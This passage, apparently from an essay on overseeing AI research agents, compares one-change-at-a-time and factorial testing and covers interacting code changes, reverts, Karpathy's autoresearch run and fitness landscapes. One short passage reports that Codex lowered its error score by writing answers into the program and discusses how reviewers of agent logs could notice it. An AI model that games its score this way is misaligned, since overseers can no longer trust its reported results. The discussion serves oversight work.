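Few studies have counted faults that need more than one change. Sukkerd and colleagues examined 305 pairs of consecutive commits in Voldemort, an open-source storage system, and found 45 in which a passing test began to fail. They applied every subset of the files changed in each commit to the version before it. In 9.3% of the failures, two groups of files worked on their own but failed when combined. In another 2.3%, some changes in the commit suppressed a failure that others would have caused. In 65%, the most common result, every subset that compiled also failed.

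*Regression Tests to Expose Change Interaction Errors* (Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury, 2013) reports a much higher share for GNU Coreutils, the standard command-line tools on Linux. In five years of commits, one bug fix in five repaired something that an earlier commit had broken, and 30% of these regressions had lasted more than two years. About two-thirds of the errors examined appeared only when an input ran several changed statements in a particular order. A test generator that targeted each change separately found only half of these interaction errors.

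One of their cases is a crash in a tool called cut. A developer made three edits to stop it from reserving memory it did not need. One edit affected when the program reserved the memory, and another affected when the program read from it. Some inputs that ran both edited lines made the program read past the end of the reserved memory. A rule of one purpose per commit would have allowed all three edits in the same commit, because the tool needed all of them to stop wasting memory.

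The two figures are hard to compare. The Voldemort study counted failures that the existing tests caught, and it treated all the edits in one file as a single change, so it would have missed the crash in cut. The Coreutils study counted individual statements and included errors that a good test suite had missed for years. Interactions may well be more common among errors that tests miss. But both studies looked mainly at changes that arrived together, and neither measured how often two separately accepted commits, like 300 and 700, combine to cause a fault.

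### What undoing a change can break

Even after finding the right change, the overseer may be unable to remove it. Git undoes an old commit by applying the opposite edit to the current version. If a later commit edited the same lines, Git reports a conflict and somebody has to resolve it by hand. If a later commit calls a function that the old one added, the opposite edit may apply cleanly but break the build.

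Even when a change reverts cleanly and the program still builds, the result is usually a program the agent never tested. If the overseer removes change 300 from version 1,000, the agent has never tested the remaining combination, because change 300 was present whenever the agent evaluated a later change. The same is true of every accepted change except the last, since undoing change 1,000 restores version 999, which the agent did test.

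Removing a faulty change may lower the score by more than the gain logged for it. Suppose a program scores 100, an agent adds A and gets 101, then adds B and gets 106. Each experiment changes one thing, and the log correctly records a gain of one point from A and five from B. A week later the overseer finds that A leaks memory and removes it, expecting to lose a point. But B depends on A, and the program scores only 97 with B alone. Removing A therefore loses nine points and leaves the program worse than before the agent started.

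Undoing a commit does not reverse its effects outside the code. If the commit changed how the program saves data, the older code may not be able to read files saved in the new format. If it changed how a model trains, the overseer has to train the model again.

Automatic reverting can remove the wrong change, which loses good work and leaves the fault in place. Whether software can revert changes safely was uncertain enough to warrant a paper, *SafeRevert*, even at Google, where commits are small and in a fixed order.

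An overseer can reduce these risks by treating a revert as another candidate. The agent removes the change, runs the full set of tests, measures the score again and compares it with the incumbent's. If the score drops by much more than the gain recorded in the log for that change, some later change probably depends on it. The overseer can then remove both changes, or keep both and repair the fault directly.

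## Testing changes separately or in combination

Delta debugging tests combinations of changes after something has gone wrong. Experimenters can also plan such tests in advance, as most statisticians have recommended since the 1920s.

The argument goes back to Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. In 1926 its director, John Russell, wrote of field experiments that "only one question should be asked at a time" (quoted in Frey, *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, 2008). Ronald Fisher, a statistician Russell had hired, took the opposite view in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), which called for "complex" experiments that vary several things at once. The transcript of Frey's lecture (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Lec 18*, 2008) describes one of Fisher's plans, which varied the amount, type and timing of a fertilizer so that every combination appeared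 in each part of the field. Statisticians now call this a factorial experiment.

### Why combined tests need fewer runs

Suppose an agent has three possible changes, A, B and C, and each score includes a random error with standard deviation σ. In a full factorial experiment, the agent runs all eight combinations once: none of the changes, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. The effect of A is the average score of the four runs with A, minus the average of the four without it:

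effect of A = (A + AB + AC + ABC) ÷ 4 − (none + B + C + BC) ÷ 4

B and C are each present in two of the four runs on either side, so their own effects cancel out. Regrouping the same eight scores gives the effects of B and C, so every run contributes to all three estimates.

Averaging four runs cuts the error variance from σ² to σ²/4. Each effect is the difference between two such averages, and their variances add, so the effect has a variance of σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2.

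An agent that tests three changes one at a time needs only four runs, one for the baseline and one for each change. But each effect is then the difference between two single runs, with a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², which is four times as large as in the factorial. To match the factorial's precision, the agent has to run the baseline and each change four times, for a total of 16 runs instead of 8. Anderson makes the same comparison in *Trimming the FAT out of Experimental Methods*. With *k* changes, one-at-a-time testing needs (*k* + 1)/2 times as many runs as the factorial for the same precision, or twice as many for three changes and four times as many for seven.

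Testing changes in combination can save a lot when each measurement is expensive. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of seven components of a treatment for depression. Detecting a small effect required 632 participants. A factorial trial can use the same people to test all seven components, whereas seven separate trials of that size would need more than 4,400.

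However, the two methods measure the same thing only if the changes do not interact. The factorial estimates a change's main effect, while one-at-a-time testing estimates its effect on the incumbent. For change A in the first section's example, these were +3.5 and −2. Extra precision also helps little if the score hardly varies between runs. With an exact measurement, four runs are enough to find what each of three changes does to the incumbent, and the other four runs in the factorial only add information about interactions.

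The statistician Cuthbert Daniel suggested in 1973 that one-at-a-time plans suit effects at least three or four times as large as the random error in a single run. If the errors follow a normal distribution, comparing two single runs gives the wrong direction about 0.2% of the time for an effect four times as large as the error, and 24% of the time for an effect the same size as the error. An agent limited to single changes may therefore do well early on, when the gains are large, but make more wrong decisions later, as the gains shrink and the noise stays the same.

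*One-Factor-at-a-Time Versus Designed Experiments* (Czitrom, 1999) describes an engineering team that used six runs to see how time and temperature affected an electrical resistance, varying one at a time. Four runs, one for each combination of two times and two temperatures, would have estimated both effects more precisely and also estimated their interaction. In another example, an engineer planned three runs to compare a standard and a new pressure and temperature, but none used the new pressure at the standard temperature. The log of an agent that follows the single-change rule will likewise lack results for some combinations of changes.

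### Running only some of the combinations

A full factorial experiment for seven changes takes 128 runs. A fractional factorial experiment runs only a planned subset of the combinations. The table shows a half fraction for three changes. The scores come from the first section's example, plus a third change, C, that has no effect.

| Run | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | 100 |
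| 2 | yes | no | yes | 98 |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | 97 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | 106 |

Each change is present in two runs and absent from two, so the experimenter can estimate all three effects:

- A: (98 + 106) ÷ 2 − (100 + 97) ÷ 2 = +3.5
- B: (97 + 106) ÷ 2 − (100 + 98) ÷ 2 = +2.5
- C: (98 + 97) ÷ 2 − (100 + 106) ÷ 2 = −5.5

The figures for A and B are correct, but the figure for C should be zero, not −5.5. C is present exactly when only one of A and B is present, so its figure reflects the low scores that A and B produce separately. The −5.5 is half the interaction of 11 between A and B, with its sign reversed.

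This is called confounding. The experimenter cannot tell from these four runs whether C is harmful or A and B work well together. If C were really worth 2 points, its estimated effect would be −3.5, and the experimenter would discard a useful change. Even so, the plan led the experimenter to the version that scores 106, which an agent under the single-change rule would never have tried.

Statisticians grade fractional designs by resolution, written in Roman numerals:

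- **Resolution III** keeps main effects separate from each other, but confounds them with interactions between two changes. The table above is an example.
- **Resolution IV** also keeps main effects separate from two-change interactions, but confounds some of those interactions with each other.
- **Resolution V** keeps all the main effects and two-change interactions separate.

A higher resolution usually takes more runs. A resolution III design can test seven changes in eight runs, but it confounds each main effect with three interactions. Chemical Processing's *Scientific Method* advises against designs this small. *Key nutritional factors and interactions during larval development of pikeperch (Sander lucioperca)* reports a resolution IV design that tested eight nutrients in the diet of young fish with 16 combinations instead of 256.

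Fisher accepted that an experimenter might sacrifice some comparisons, provided there was good reason to think them unimportant. An overseer worried about interactions in an agent's work usually doesn't know which ones can be ignored.

### The bearing experiment

A well-known argument for factorial experiments comes from SKF, a Swedish bearing manufacturer. In *Do Interactions Matter?*, Box (1989) describes how SKF engineer Christer Hellstrand tested three changes to a standard bearing in all eight combinations. He changed the heat treatment of the inner ring, the osculation of the outer ring (how closely its groove fits the balls) and the design of the cage that holds the balls apart.

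The cage design made little difference, so the eight runs amount to two copies of a four-run experiment on the other two changes. Averaged over the two cages, the bearing's relative life was 18 with neither change, 23 with one of them, 21 with the other and 106 with both. The interaction is:

106 − 23 − 21 + 18 = 80

If the two effects added up, the bearing with both changes would have had a life of 26. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a life of only about 27, so the interaction remains on a logarithmic scale.

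Companies had made bearings like this for decades. Box thinks they probably missed the improvement because engineers changed one factor at a time. He compares the result to a rabbit-breeding experiment in which an empty hutch, a female alone and a male alone each produce no young, and a pair produces eight.

But a keep-or-revert loop would get different results in the two cases. A rabbit of either sex achieves nothing alone, so the loop would remove it before trying the other. In the bearing experiment, each change helped slightly on its own, so an agent that measured bearing life exactly would have gone from 18 to 23 to 106, or from 18 to 21 to 106, while making one change at a time.

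The agent could still miss the improvement if noise hid the gain from the first change. Suppose each measured life has a random error of 5. If the agent compared one run with the change to one run without it, it would have a 24% chance of rejecting the 5-point change and a 34% chance of rejecting the 3-point change. After rejecting one change, the agent would test the other on the original bearing, where it too adds only a few points. The agent would reach 106 only if it kept that second change and later retried the one it had rejected.

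Requiring a minimum gain can cause the same problem. Made separately, the two changes extend the bearing's life by 28% and 17%. If the overseer requires a 30% gain, the agent rejects both. If the requirement is 25%, an agent that begins with the weaker change rejects it, keeps the stronger one, and again has to go back to the change it rejected. The autoresearch instructions to drop small gains if they add awkward code could also lead an agent to reject a first change like this.

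A factorial experiment doesn't depend on the first step, because the experimenter tests the combination regardless of how the separate changes performed. Box also points out that SKF's engineers could spot the bearing life of 106 just by looking at the numbers, without a statistical test.

### When one change at a time does better

A factorial plan also has drawbacks. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1947 that it uses runs on combinations that may be of no interest, and argued that a search for the best version should adjust after each result. Even Box, in *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, suggests that many engineers resist statistics because a plan fixed in advance takes away flexibility they need.

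The speed of testing also affects whether to combine changes. Fisher had to wait for a harvest, so it made sense to test many things at once. Daniel's *Fractional Replication in Industrial Research* notes that industrial experimenters get their results much faster. An autoresearch agent gets a result every five minutes.

People may also stop before they finish a plan. Frey found that a maker of farm equipment had left more than half of its planned robustness experiments unfinished. In one case, the engineers found a good enough solution in the third experiment and cancelled the rest. An adaptive search that stops early still provides the best version found so far, whereas an unfinished factorial experiment may leave some effects impossible to separate.

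Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, compared the two approaches using 27 full factorial experiments from published work in engineering and science. The experiments covered 66 measured outcomes, such as the roughness of a machined surface. Since every combination had a known result, the researchers could simulate any plan by looking up the results of the runs it would have used.

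Their adaptive plan is one pass of a keep-or-revert loop. It starts from a random combination, changes each factor in turn, and keeps the setting that gives the best result so far. They compared it with the smallest suitable orthogonal array, a balanced design of at least resolution III like the half fraction above. The array plan estimates each factor's main effect and picks the better setting for each. They gave both plans the same number of runs and repeated each simulation 1,000 times at each noise level.

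The table gives the average improvement on a scale where 0 is the average of all combinations and 100 is the best one. In each cell, the adaptive plan comes first and the array second. Interaction strength is the share of the variation between combinations that main effects do not explain. Noise is the random error as a multiple of the typical variation between combinations.

| Interaction strength | Outcomes | No noise | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 |
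|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (under 10%) | 19 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 92 | 69 / 75 |
| Moderate (10–25%) | 16 | 96 / 90 | 83 / 84 | 64 / 70 |
| Strong (25–50%) | 10 | 86 / 67 | 72 / 64 | 56 / 50 |
| Dominant (over 50%) | 21 | 80 / 39 | 70 / 35 | 59 / 35 |

Frey and colleagues conclude that the adaptive plan tends to do better than the array if the noise is below about a quarter of the factor effects, or if interactions make up more than a quarter of them. The array does better when interactions are weak and noise is high, but its average lead is never more than 6 points. The adaptive plan's largest lead is 43 points.

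Changing one thing at a time does best when interactions are strong because the adaptive plan tests each change on the version the experimenter will keep, while the array averages the change's effect over settings that the final version may not have.

One of their examples is a spraying process adjusted to make a ceramic coating less porous. Across all 16 combinations, porosity averaged 6.3% with four detonations per second and 4.7% with two, so the array plan always led to two. But with the other three factors at their best settings, porosity was 1.0% at four detonations per second and 2.1% at two. Without noise, the array plan never reached the 1.0% combination. The adaptive plan reached it in some orders of testing but not in others, and achieved 90% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 75% for the array plan.

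This result is strong evidence against small fractional designs, but it provides little evidence about full factorials. A full factorial of the coating process would have included the best version among its 16 runs. Each experiment also had at most six factors, all known in advance. The simulated noise was independent from run to run, so the study did not test what happens if a machine gradually slows down. Such drift can mislead an agent that tests changes in sequence, while a factorial experimenter can reduce the risk by running the combinations in random order.

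The random starting point is a bigger problem when applying these results to agents. In the first section's example, interactions account for 62% of the variation, which puts the example in the dominant group. An adaptive search that starts from one of the four versions at random and tries the two changes in random order reaches 106 half the time, but it never does when it starts from the version at 100. An agent usually starts from a program that somebody has already improved, and every change it accepts uses up another easy gain. The study therefore probably overstates how well one-at-a-time testing would work late in an agent's run.

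Sudarsanam and Frey (2011) propose running several adaptive searches from different starting points and combining their conclusions. In the same example, a search that starts with only A or only B in place has an even chance of reaching 106.

### Noticing that the test is wrong

Besides finding better versions, an experimenter may need to notice that the test itself is faulty. Savoie and Frey (2012) studied this in *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models* with 54 engineers at Draper Laboratory, an American engineering organisation. The engineers had a median of 12 years' experience. Each used a computer simulation of a small catapult and had to choose between two options for each of seven settings so that a ball would land close to a target.

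The simulation contained a deliberate mistake that swapped the masses of the aluminium and magnesium arms. Nobody told the engineers about it. They were told only to treat the simulation as if a colleague had sent it and they were running it for the first time.

Half of the engineers, chosen at random, used the adaptive one-at-a-time plan. The others tested the seven settings with an eight-run fractional factorial. After the first run, all of them had to predict each result before seeing it. In the interview afterwards, 14 of the 27 who changed one setting at a time identified the mistake without being told there was one, compared with 1 of the 27 who used the fractional factorial. A difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 8,000 experiments.

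Knowledge of physics helped, but the choice of plan mattered more. Savoie and Frey estimate that an engineer would have needed a knowledge score more than two standard deviations above average to make up for using the fractional factorial.

They attribute this to people checking a result by comparing it with an earlier one. If only the arm has changed, an engineer can work out whether the ball should go further. In the fractional factorial, any two runs differ in four of the seven settings, so the engineer has to estimate four effects and add them up. Video recordings support this explanation. Engineers who changed one setting at a time looked surprised in 85% of the cases where the mistake affected the comparison they were making, and in 40% of the others. Engineers using the fractional factorial looked surprised in 48% and 42% of these cases respectively, so their surprise was hardly related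 to the mistake.

Savoie and Frey also consider other explanations. The engineers may have trusted the factorial too much to question its results, forgotten their expectations by the time they saw the estimated effects, or been too busy following the plan. Being too busy might matter less in a project that lasts for weeks.

The study matters for oversight because someone who reviews an agent's log also has to judge results from a test that may be faulty. In the Quran verse experiment described earlier, Codex lowered its error by writing answers into the program. If an edit only adds a list of verse numbers and the error then falls sharply, a reviewer has a good chance of seeing what happened. The same list would be easier to miss among four edits with one combined score.

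It is less clear how well the result applies to reviewing agents in general:

- The engineers could predict the effect of a heavier arm from basic physics. Few reviewers can predict whether a different activation function will help a model, so a wrong result may not surprise them.
- The engineers made a prediction before almost every result. A reviewer who reads a finished log already knows the score, which makes it easy to find a reason for it.
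- The mistake affected a single setting. As Savoie and Frey point out, some mistakes appear only when several settings change, and one-at-a-time testing may not reveal those.
- All the reviewers were human and worked alone. A language model that reviews another agent's work might find it easier to add up four effects, or might miss the mistake for other reasons.

The study also tested only one simulation, at one organisation, and nearly half of the engineers who changed one setting at a time still missed the mistake.

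Savoie and Frey advise engineers to include at least a few comparisons simple enough to understand fully. They do not recommend giving up factorial experiments, and a full factorial already contains such comparisons. With three changes, it has 12 pairs of runs that differ by only one change, while the half fraction in the table above has none. An overseer who lets an agent test combinations can therefore ask for some single-change pairs and have the reviewer write down the expected direction of each difference before seeing the scores.

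### Adding runs to a one-at-a-time plan

An agent can start by testing one change at a time and add tests of combinations later. Daniel's 1973 article describes ways to add a few runs to a one-at-a-time plan so that it can also detect interactions. In *Augmenting One-Factor-at-a-Time Data to Build a DOE*, Kraber (2022) similarly advises engineers to map the combinations already tested, then add runs to fill the gaps.

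For a pair of changes, one extra run is often enough, because the agent's log already has three of the four scores. If the agent rejected both changes, it only has to run them together. If it accepted another change between the two trials, the trials used different incumbents, and it also has to repeat one of the trials.

The new run with both changes differs from each single-change run by only one change, so a reviewer can still make the simple comparisons that helped Savoie and Frey's engineers. But the estimate of the interaction is less precise than the estimate of either effect because it combines four single runs. If the random error in each run has a standard deviation of σ, the interaction estimate has a standard deviation of 2σ. With a σ of 5 points, that is 10 points, so an interaction of 11 would be hard to distinguish from chance unless the agent repeated the runs.

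Testing every pair also takes longer as the number of changes grows. Three changes have 3 pairs, seven have 21 and twenty have 190. At five minutes a run, 190 extra runs take about 16 hours, while testing every combination of twenty changes would take ten years. The agent can save time by starting with pairs that have a plausible reason to interact, such as two changes to the same part of the program. But testing pairs will miss three changes that help only when all three are present.

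## How often improvements interact, and when that blocks progress

Whether changes are worth testing in pairs depends on how often they interact and how often those interactions block an agent's progress. The broadest figures on frequency come from engineering experiments. There is less evidence from AI agents, and some of it is easy to misread.

### Frequency in published experiments

*Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (Li, Sudarsanam and Frey, 2006) pooled 113 sets of results from published factorial experiments. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) analyses the same data. The researchers counted an effect as active if it stood out clearly from the many small effects in the same experiment. About 41% of main effects were active, compared with about 11% of two-factor interactions and 7% of three-factor interactions.

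Even if only 11% of pairs interact, a set of changes can contain many interactions. At that rate, three changes would have a one-in-three chance of containing an interacting pair, seven would contain two or three, and twenty would contain about 21. This fits the 27 experiments that Frey and colleagues used to compare test plans, where interactions explained more than a quarter of the variation in 31 of the 66 outcomes.

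Active interactions mostly involved factors that also mattered on their own. When both factors had active main effects, about 33% of the interactions between them were active. The figure fell to about 4.5% when only one factor was active, and to about 0.5% when neither was. Statisticians call this pattern effect heredity. It gives an agent a rough guide to which pairs of changes to try. If the rates carry over, two changes that each moved the score noticeably, even downwards, are much more likely to interact than two that did nothing. An agent that tested only pairs of changes that did nothing on their own would need about 200 tests to find one active interaction, and it might well be harmful.

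However, the pattern doesn't cover every case. A change that helps in one setting and hurts in another can have a main effect near zero because the gains and losses cancel. An agent's log also doesn't record main effects.

The survey also found that most active interactions have a consistent direction. When experimenters set two factors to raise a measured quantity, the interaction usually raised it further, but when they set both to lower it, the interaction usually made the reduction smaller, as in the earlier running-time example. An agent's gains in reducing an error or a running time are therefore likely to overlap somewhat, although part of this overlap comes only from the choice of scale.

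Published experiments are not a fair sample of the changes an agent might try, and the bias runs in several directions:

- Engineers test factors that they already expect to matter. Most of an agent's changes are guesses that fail, so the 41% figure is probably far too high for them.
- Authors like to publish and teach experiments with a striking interaction, such as the one on bearings, which would inflate the interaction figures.
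- Engineers usually choose settings at which every combination will at least run. This leaves out the most violent interactions, like a pair of edits that crash a program.
- The definition of "active" is relative. If an experiment contains many moderate interactions, they raise the bar for one another, and few of them stand out.

The survey suggests that few pairs of factors interact and that interactions occur mostly among factors that matter. It is weaker evidence for any particular percentage in software.

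### Karpathy's twenty changes

Karpathy's two-day autoresearch run seems to show that an agent's improvements work together. The agent worked on a 12-layer version of nanochat, Karpathy's small language model, and kept about 20 of roughly 700 changes. Karpathy reported that these were additive, which gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* interprets as meaning that they didn't cancel each other out. The changes also improved a 24-layer model. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, they cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

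According to the leaderboard, the improved model learned enough from less text, so Karpathy cut the training data by 8%, from 9.5 tokens per parameter to 8.7. This accounts for most of the 11% time saving. Five identical runs still averaged 0.2690 on the benchmark, above GPT-2's 0.2565.

The gains in a keep-or-revert log always sum to the total, apart from noise, because the agent measures each change on top of the ones it has already accepted. This holds even if one change depends on another, as in the memory-leak example earlier, so neither the sum nor a successful run with all twenty changes in place shows that their effects are additive. To check for interactions, an experimenter has to measure each change on the original program as well, or remove each one from the final version.

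A keep-or-revert loop also selects changes that combine well. Suppose the current program already contains change A, and the agent tests six candidates. On the original program, three would be worth +1 each and three would be worth −1 each. In each group, one candidate clashes with A, one is unaffected by it, and one works well with it. The table shows what each candidate is worth with A in place.

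| Worth without A | Clashes with A (−2) | No interaction | Works well with A (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1, rejected | +1, kept | +3, kept |
| −1 | −3, rejected | −1, rejected | +1, kept |

The average interaction with A is zero across all six candidates, but +1.3 across the three that the agent keeps. After many rounds of this selection, the surviving changes are unlikely to interfere with each other.

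Their compatibility is therefore weak evidence about the 680 or so changes that Karpathy's agent rejected. The agent tested each of those against only the version that was current at the time, and some might have worked with each other or with a later version. Testing each of the roughly 231,000 possible pairs once, at five minutes a run, would take more than two years.

How often improvements interact also depends on the kind of change. Several of the improvements that gu-log lists corrected oversights. One attention mechanism was too diffuse because it lacked a multiplier, some embeddings had no regularisation, and Karpathy had forgotten to tune another attention setting. Repairs like these tend to help regardless of what else is in the program. The program was also small, at 630 lines according to Kahn, who reports Karpathy's view that the work gets far more complex at the scale of a leading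 lab.

Batch size and model depth clearly interacted even in this small project. Karpathy had tuned the batch size to about half a million tokens on the 12-layer model, and later found that a 26-layer model did better with a million. He then made the program calculate the batch size from the depth.

In a Hacker News comment, Karpathy describes a second round of autoresearch that cut the time again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. He had told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and the changes that helped included new architecture code as well as better settings. This suggests that the agent had run short of ideas in the first round, rather than reached a version that could be improved only by making several changes together.

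### Components of evolved agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, studied methods that improve an agent by revising its harness (the prompts, tools and code around the language model) but not the model itself. The agents handled customer-service tasks for a bank or coding tasks in a terminal. The researchers picked out two groups of changes in each of eight winning agents. To measure the groups separately, they added each one alone to the agent that the method had started from, and ran every version eight times on every task.

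The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. MiniSWE and Codex are the two harnesses, and AHE, HyperAgents and GEPA are the methods that revised them. The last column shows the interaction in percentage points, with its 95% interval.

| Tasks | Harness and method | Start | A only | B only | Winner | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | MiniSWE, AHE | 27.4 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 0.0 (−4.5 to 4.9) |
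| Banking | MiniSWE, HyperAgents | 27.4 | 34.4 | 32.0 | 32.6 | −6.3 (−11.7 to −1.2) |
| Banking | Codex, AHE | 30.3 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 36.2 | +2.1 (−2.2 to 6.2) |
| Banking | Codex, HyperAgents | 30.3 | 37.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 | −6.6 (−12.6 to −0.6) |
| Coding | MiniSWE, AHE | 65.9 | 67.7 | 69.1 | 70.2 | |
| Coding | MiniSWE, GEPA | 65.9 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 68.5 | |
| Coding | Codex, AHE | 69.9 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 72.1 | |
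| Coding | Codex, HyperAgents | 69.9 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 72.6 | |

Six of the eight winners were more reliable than either of their components alone. This alone doesn't show that the components interact, because two helpful changes that don't interact will also beat either one alone when combined. In the first row, for example, the winner beats both components, but the estimated interaction is zero.

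The two interactions that clearly differ from zero are both negative. In the Codex agent from HyperAgents, one component alone raised the success rate by 6.9 points and the other alone by 6.2, but together they raised it by only 6.6. The second component adds little to the first, probably because both consist largely of written guidance on the same subjects, such as how to check a tool and format its arguments.

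A single-change rule would probably have done no harm in these two cases. In the MiniSWE agent from HyperAgents, component A alone reached 34.4%, and adding B lowered the score to 32.6%. An agent that tried A first would have kept it, rejected B, and ended up with a simpler harness that performed about as well or better.

The three methods that produced these eight agents have no such rule and accept any candidate that completes its evaluation, whether or not it improves the score. Changes that overlapped or clashed could therefore survive more easily than in Karpathy's loop, which may partly explain why this study found interference and Karpathy did not.

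In the last row, only the combination beat the starting agent. On these figures, a keep-or-revert loop would have rejected both components, as it does in the example with scores of 100, 98, 97 and 106. But for the coding tasks, A and B are only some of the changes in the winning agent, so the improvement could have come from another change, which is also why the coding rows give no interaction. The losses are also small. The starting agent's score varied between passes with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so an average over eight passes has a standard error of about 0.8. If the other versions varied as much, a loss of 0.8 could easily be chance, and even a loss of 1.9 would be uncertain.

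The study therefore gives good evidence that components can overlap, and one suggestive case of components that need each other. It can't show how common either relationship is, since it covers too few agents and they were chosen partly because their changes were easy to separate.

### Size and sign

An overseer can't judge how much a single-change rule will hinder progress from the frequency of interactions alone, because a large interaction can be harmless to the search and a small one can stop it. The table shows four possibilities for a program that starts at 100.

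| Interaction | A alone | B alone | Both | What happens under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 103 | 105 | 108 | The agent keeps both in either order |
| Changes the size of the gains | 103 | 105 | 106 | The agent keeps both in either order, but the second gain is smaller |
| Changes the sign of A's effect | 98 | 105 | 109 | The agent has to accept B before A |
| Changes the sign of both effects | 98 | 97 | 106 | The agent rejects both |

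An interaction that changes only the size of a gain doesn't block progress, provided the agent can measure the smaller gain. In the third row, the agent can reach 109 by accepting B and then A, but if it tries A first, it will reject A and must try it again after accepting B. The scores of the Codex banking agent from AHE follow this pattern: 30.3 at the start, 29.6 with A, 34.8 with B and 36.2 with both (although the interval for that interaction includes zero). A rule that lets the agent retry rejected ideas after each success would handle such cases.

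Only the last row needs a coupled change. Biologists have studied this problem because natural selection also has trouble passing through a harmful intermediate step. They call the set of all versions and their scores a fitness landscape, and a local optimum a peak. Poelwijk, Tănase-Nicola and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes*, proved that a landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains a pair of changes like the one in the last row. A short argument shows why, assuming that no two versions score the same:

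1. Suppose there are two peaks. Consider every route between them that makes or undoes one change at a time, and choose the route whose lowest point is as high as possible.
2. Call the lowest version on that route V. The versions just before and after it, U and W, both score higher.
3. U and W each differ from V by one change. Let X be the version that makes both of those changes to V.
4. If X scored higher than V, a route through X would avoid V and have a higher lowest point. But the chosen route is already the best in that respect, so X must score lower than V.
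5. U and W therefore both beat V and X. To get from U to W, the agent has to undo one change and make another. Either step alone leads to V or X and lowers the score.

So the pair can also be a removal and an addition. For example, one component might be replaced by another that does the same job, where the program does worse with both components or neither than with just one.

A pair like this doesn't always create a second peak, so the theorem's converse is false. If a third change, C, improves the incumbent and also makes A harmless without B, the agent can accept C, then A, then B.

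The theorem also assumes that the agent can undo earlier changes. Suppose A raises the score from 100 to 103, B then raises it to 108, and the program would score 110 with B alone. There is only one peak, at 110, and the agent can reach it by removing A. An agent that only adds changes will stay at 108. Overseers can avoid this kind of trap, without allowing coupled changes, by asking the agent to test removing earlier changes from time to time.

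### How interdependence multiplies local optima

In *The Origins of Order* (1993), the biologist Stuart Kauffman describes a simple model for studying what happens as more parts of a system depend on each other. The system has N parts, each in one of two states. Each part contributes a random amount to the score, and that amount depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. The overall score is the average of the contributions.

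If K is zero, each part has one best state whatever the others do, so there is a single peak, and an agent that changes one part at a time will reach it. As K rises, each change also alters the contributions of more of the other parts. With 20 parts and K = 4, switching one part replaces about five of the 20 contributions with new random amounts. With K = 19, it replaces all of them, so the new score is unrelated to the old one.

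It is easy to count the local optima in that extreme case. A version has N neighbours that differ from it by one change. It is a local optimum if it has the highest score among the N + 1 versions in this group, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1) when all scores are random. There are 2ᴺ versions, so the expected number of local optima is:

2ᴺ ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose each part of a system has two versions, and every combination of versions has an independent random score. With 10 parts, an average of about 93 combinations can't be improved by changing a single part. With 20 parts, the average is about 50,000. A search that changes one part at a time and accepts only improvements soon gets stuck on one of these combinations, and usually not on one of the best.

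Programmers avoid this extreme in real programs by dividing them into modules, so that most parts don't depend on most others. The survey of published experiments also suggests that interactions are fairly sparse. A modular program can be much easier to improve than its number of local optima suggests. Suppose a program contains ten pairs of changes, each like the 100/98/97/106 example, and the pairs don't affect one another. Each pair has two stable arrangements, both changes or neither, so the program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 local optima. An agent under a single-change rule would stay on the worst of them, but one that knew which changes belonged together could reach the best with only ten tests, one for each pair.

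How much the rule slows progress therefore depends more on how many changes have to be made together than on the number of local optima. Ten groups of two changes are manageable, but one group of twenty has over a million combinations, and testing only some of the changes may show no improvement.

### Which orders of change are passable

In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations in a bacterial enzyme that together increase resistance to an antibiotic by a factor of about 100,000. They measured all 32 combinations of the mutations and checked which routes from the original enzyme to the resistant one increased resistance at every step.

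Five mutations can occur in 120 different orders. In 102 of them, at least one step failed to increase resistance, so natural selection could follow only the other 18. Four of the five mutations increased resistance in some combinations but not in others.

An agent that tried each of these five changes once, in random order, and kept only improvements would have a 15% chance of ending up with all five, because only 18 of the 120 possible orders are passable. The best version still does not require a coupled change, since each of those 18 orders reaches it one change at a time. An agent that retried its rejected changes after each success would have more chances to find a passable order, though how many more depends on whether the landscape also contains dead ends.

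The enzyme example shows that a sequence of small improvements may exist and still be easy to miss, even if every measurement is exact. But it is a single case, and scientists already knew that the five mutations worked well together, so we can't infer from it how often an agent's changes have this structure.

### How noise closes an open route

Measurements of an agent's work are rarely exact. Suppose a route has five steps, each of which truly improves the score, and the agent compares one run of the candidate with one run of the incumbent. Assuming independent, normally distributed errors, the table shows how often the agent will keep a helpful change and how often it will keep all five the first time it tries each one.

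| True gain per step, relative to the random error in one run | Keeps one step | Keeps all five |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 99.8% | 99% |
| 2 times | 92% | 66% |
| Equal | 76% | 25% |
| Half | 64% | 11% |

Even when a series of single-change improvements exists in theory, an agent can thus find it nearly impossible to follow in practice. If the agent stopped, an overseer couldn't tell from the log alone whether the remaining improvements worked only in combination or the agent could no longer detect them.

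The loop makes this worse if it stores the incumbent's score and never measures it again. Suppose an agent tries 20 changes that make no difference and accepts each one that beats the stored score. The stored score will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high on average, because it is the highest of 21 runs. A change that improves the program by one standard deviation then has only about a one-in-five chance of beating that score. If the agent reran the incumbent alongside each candidate, the chance would rise to 76%.

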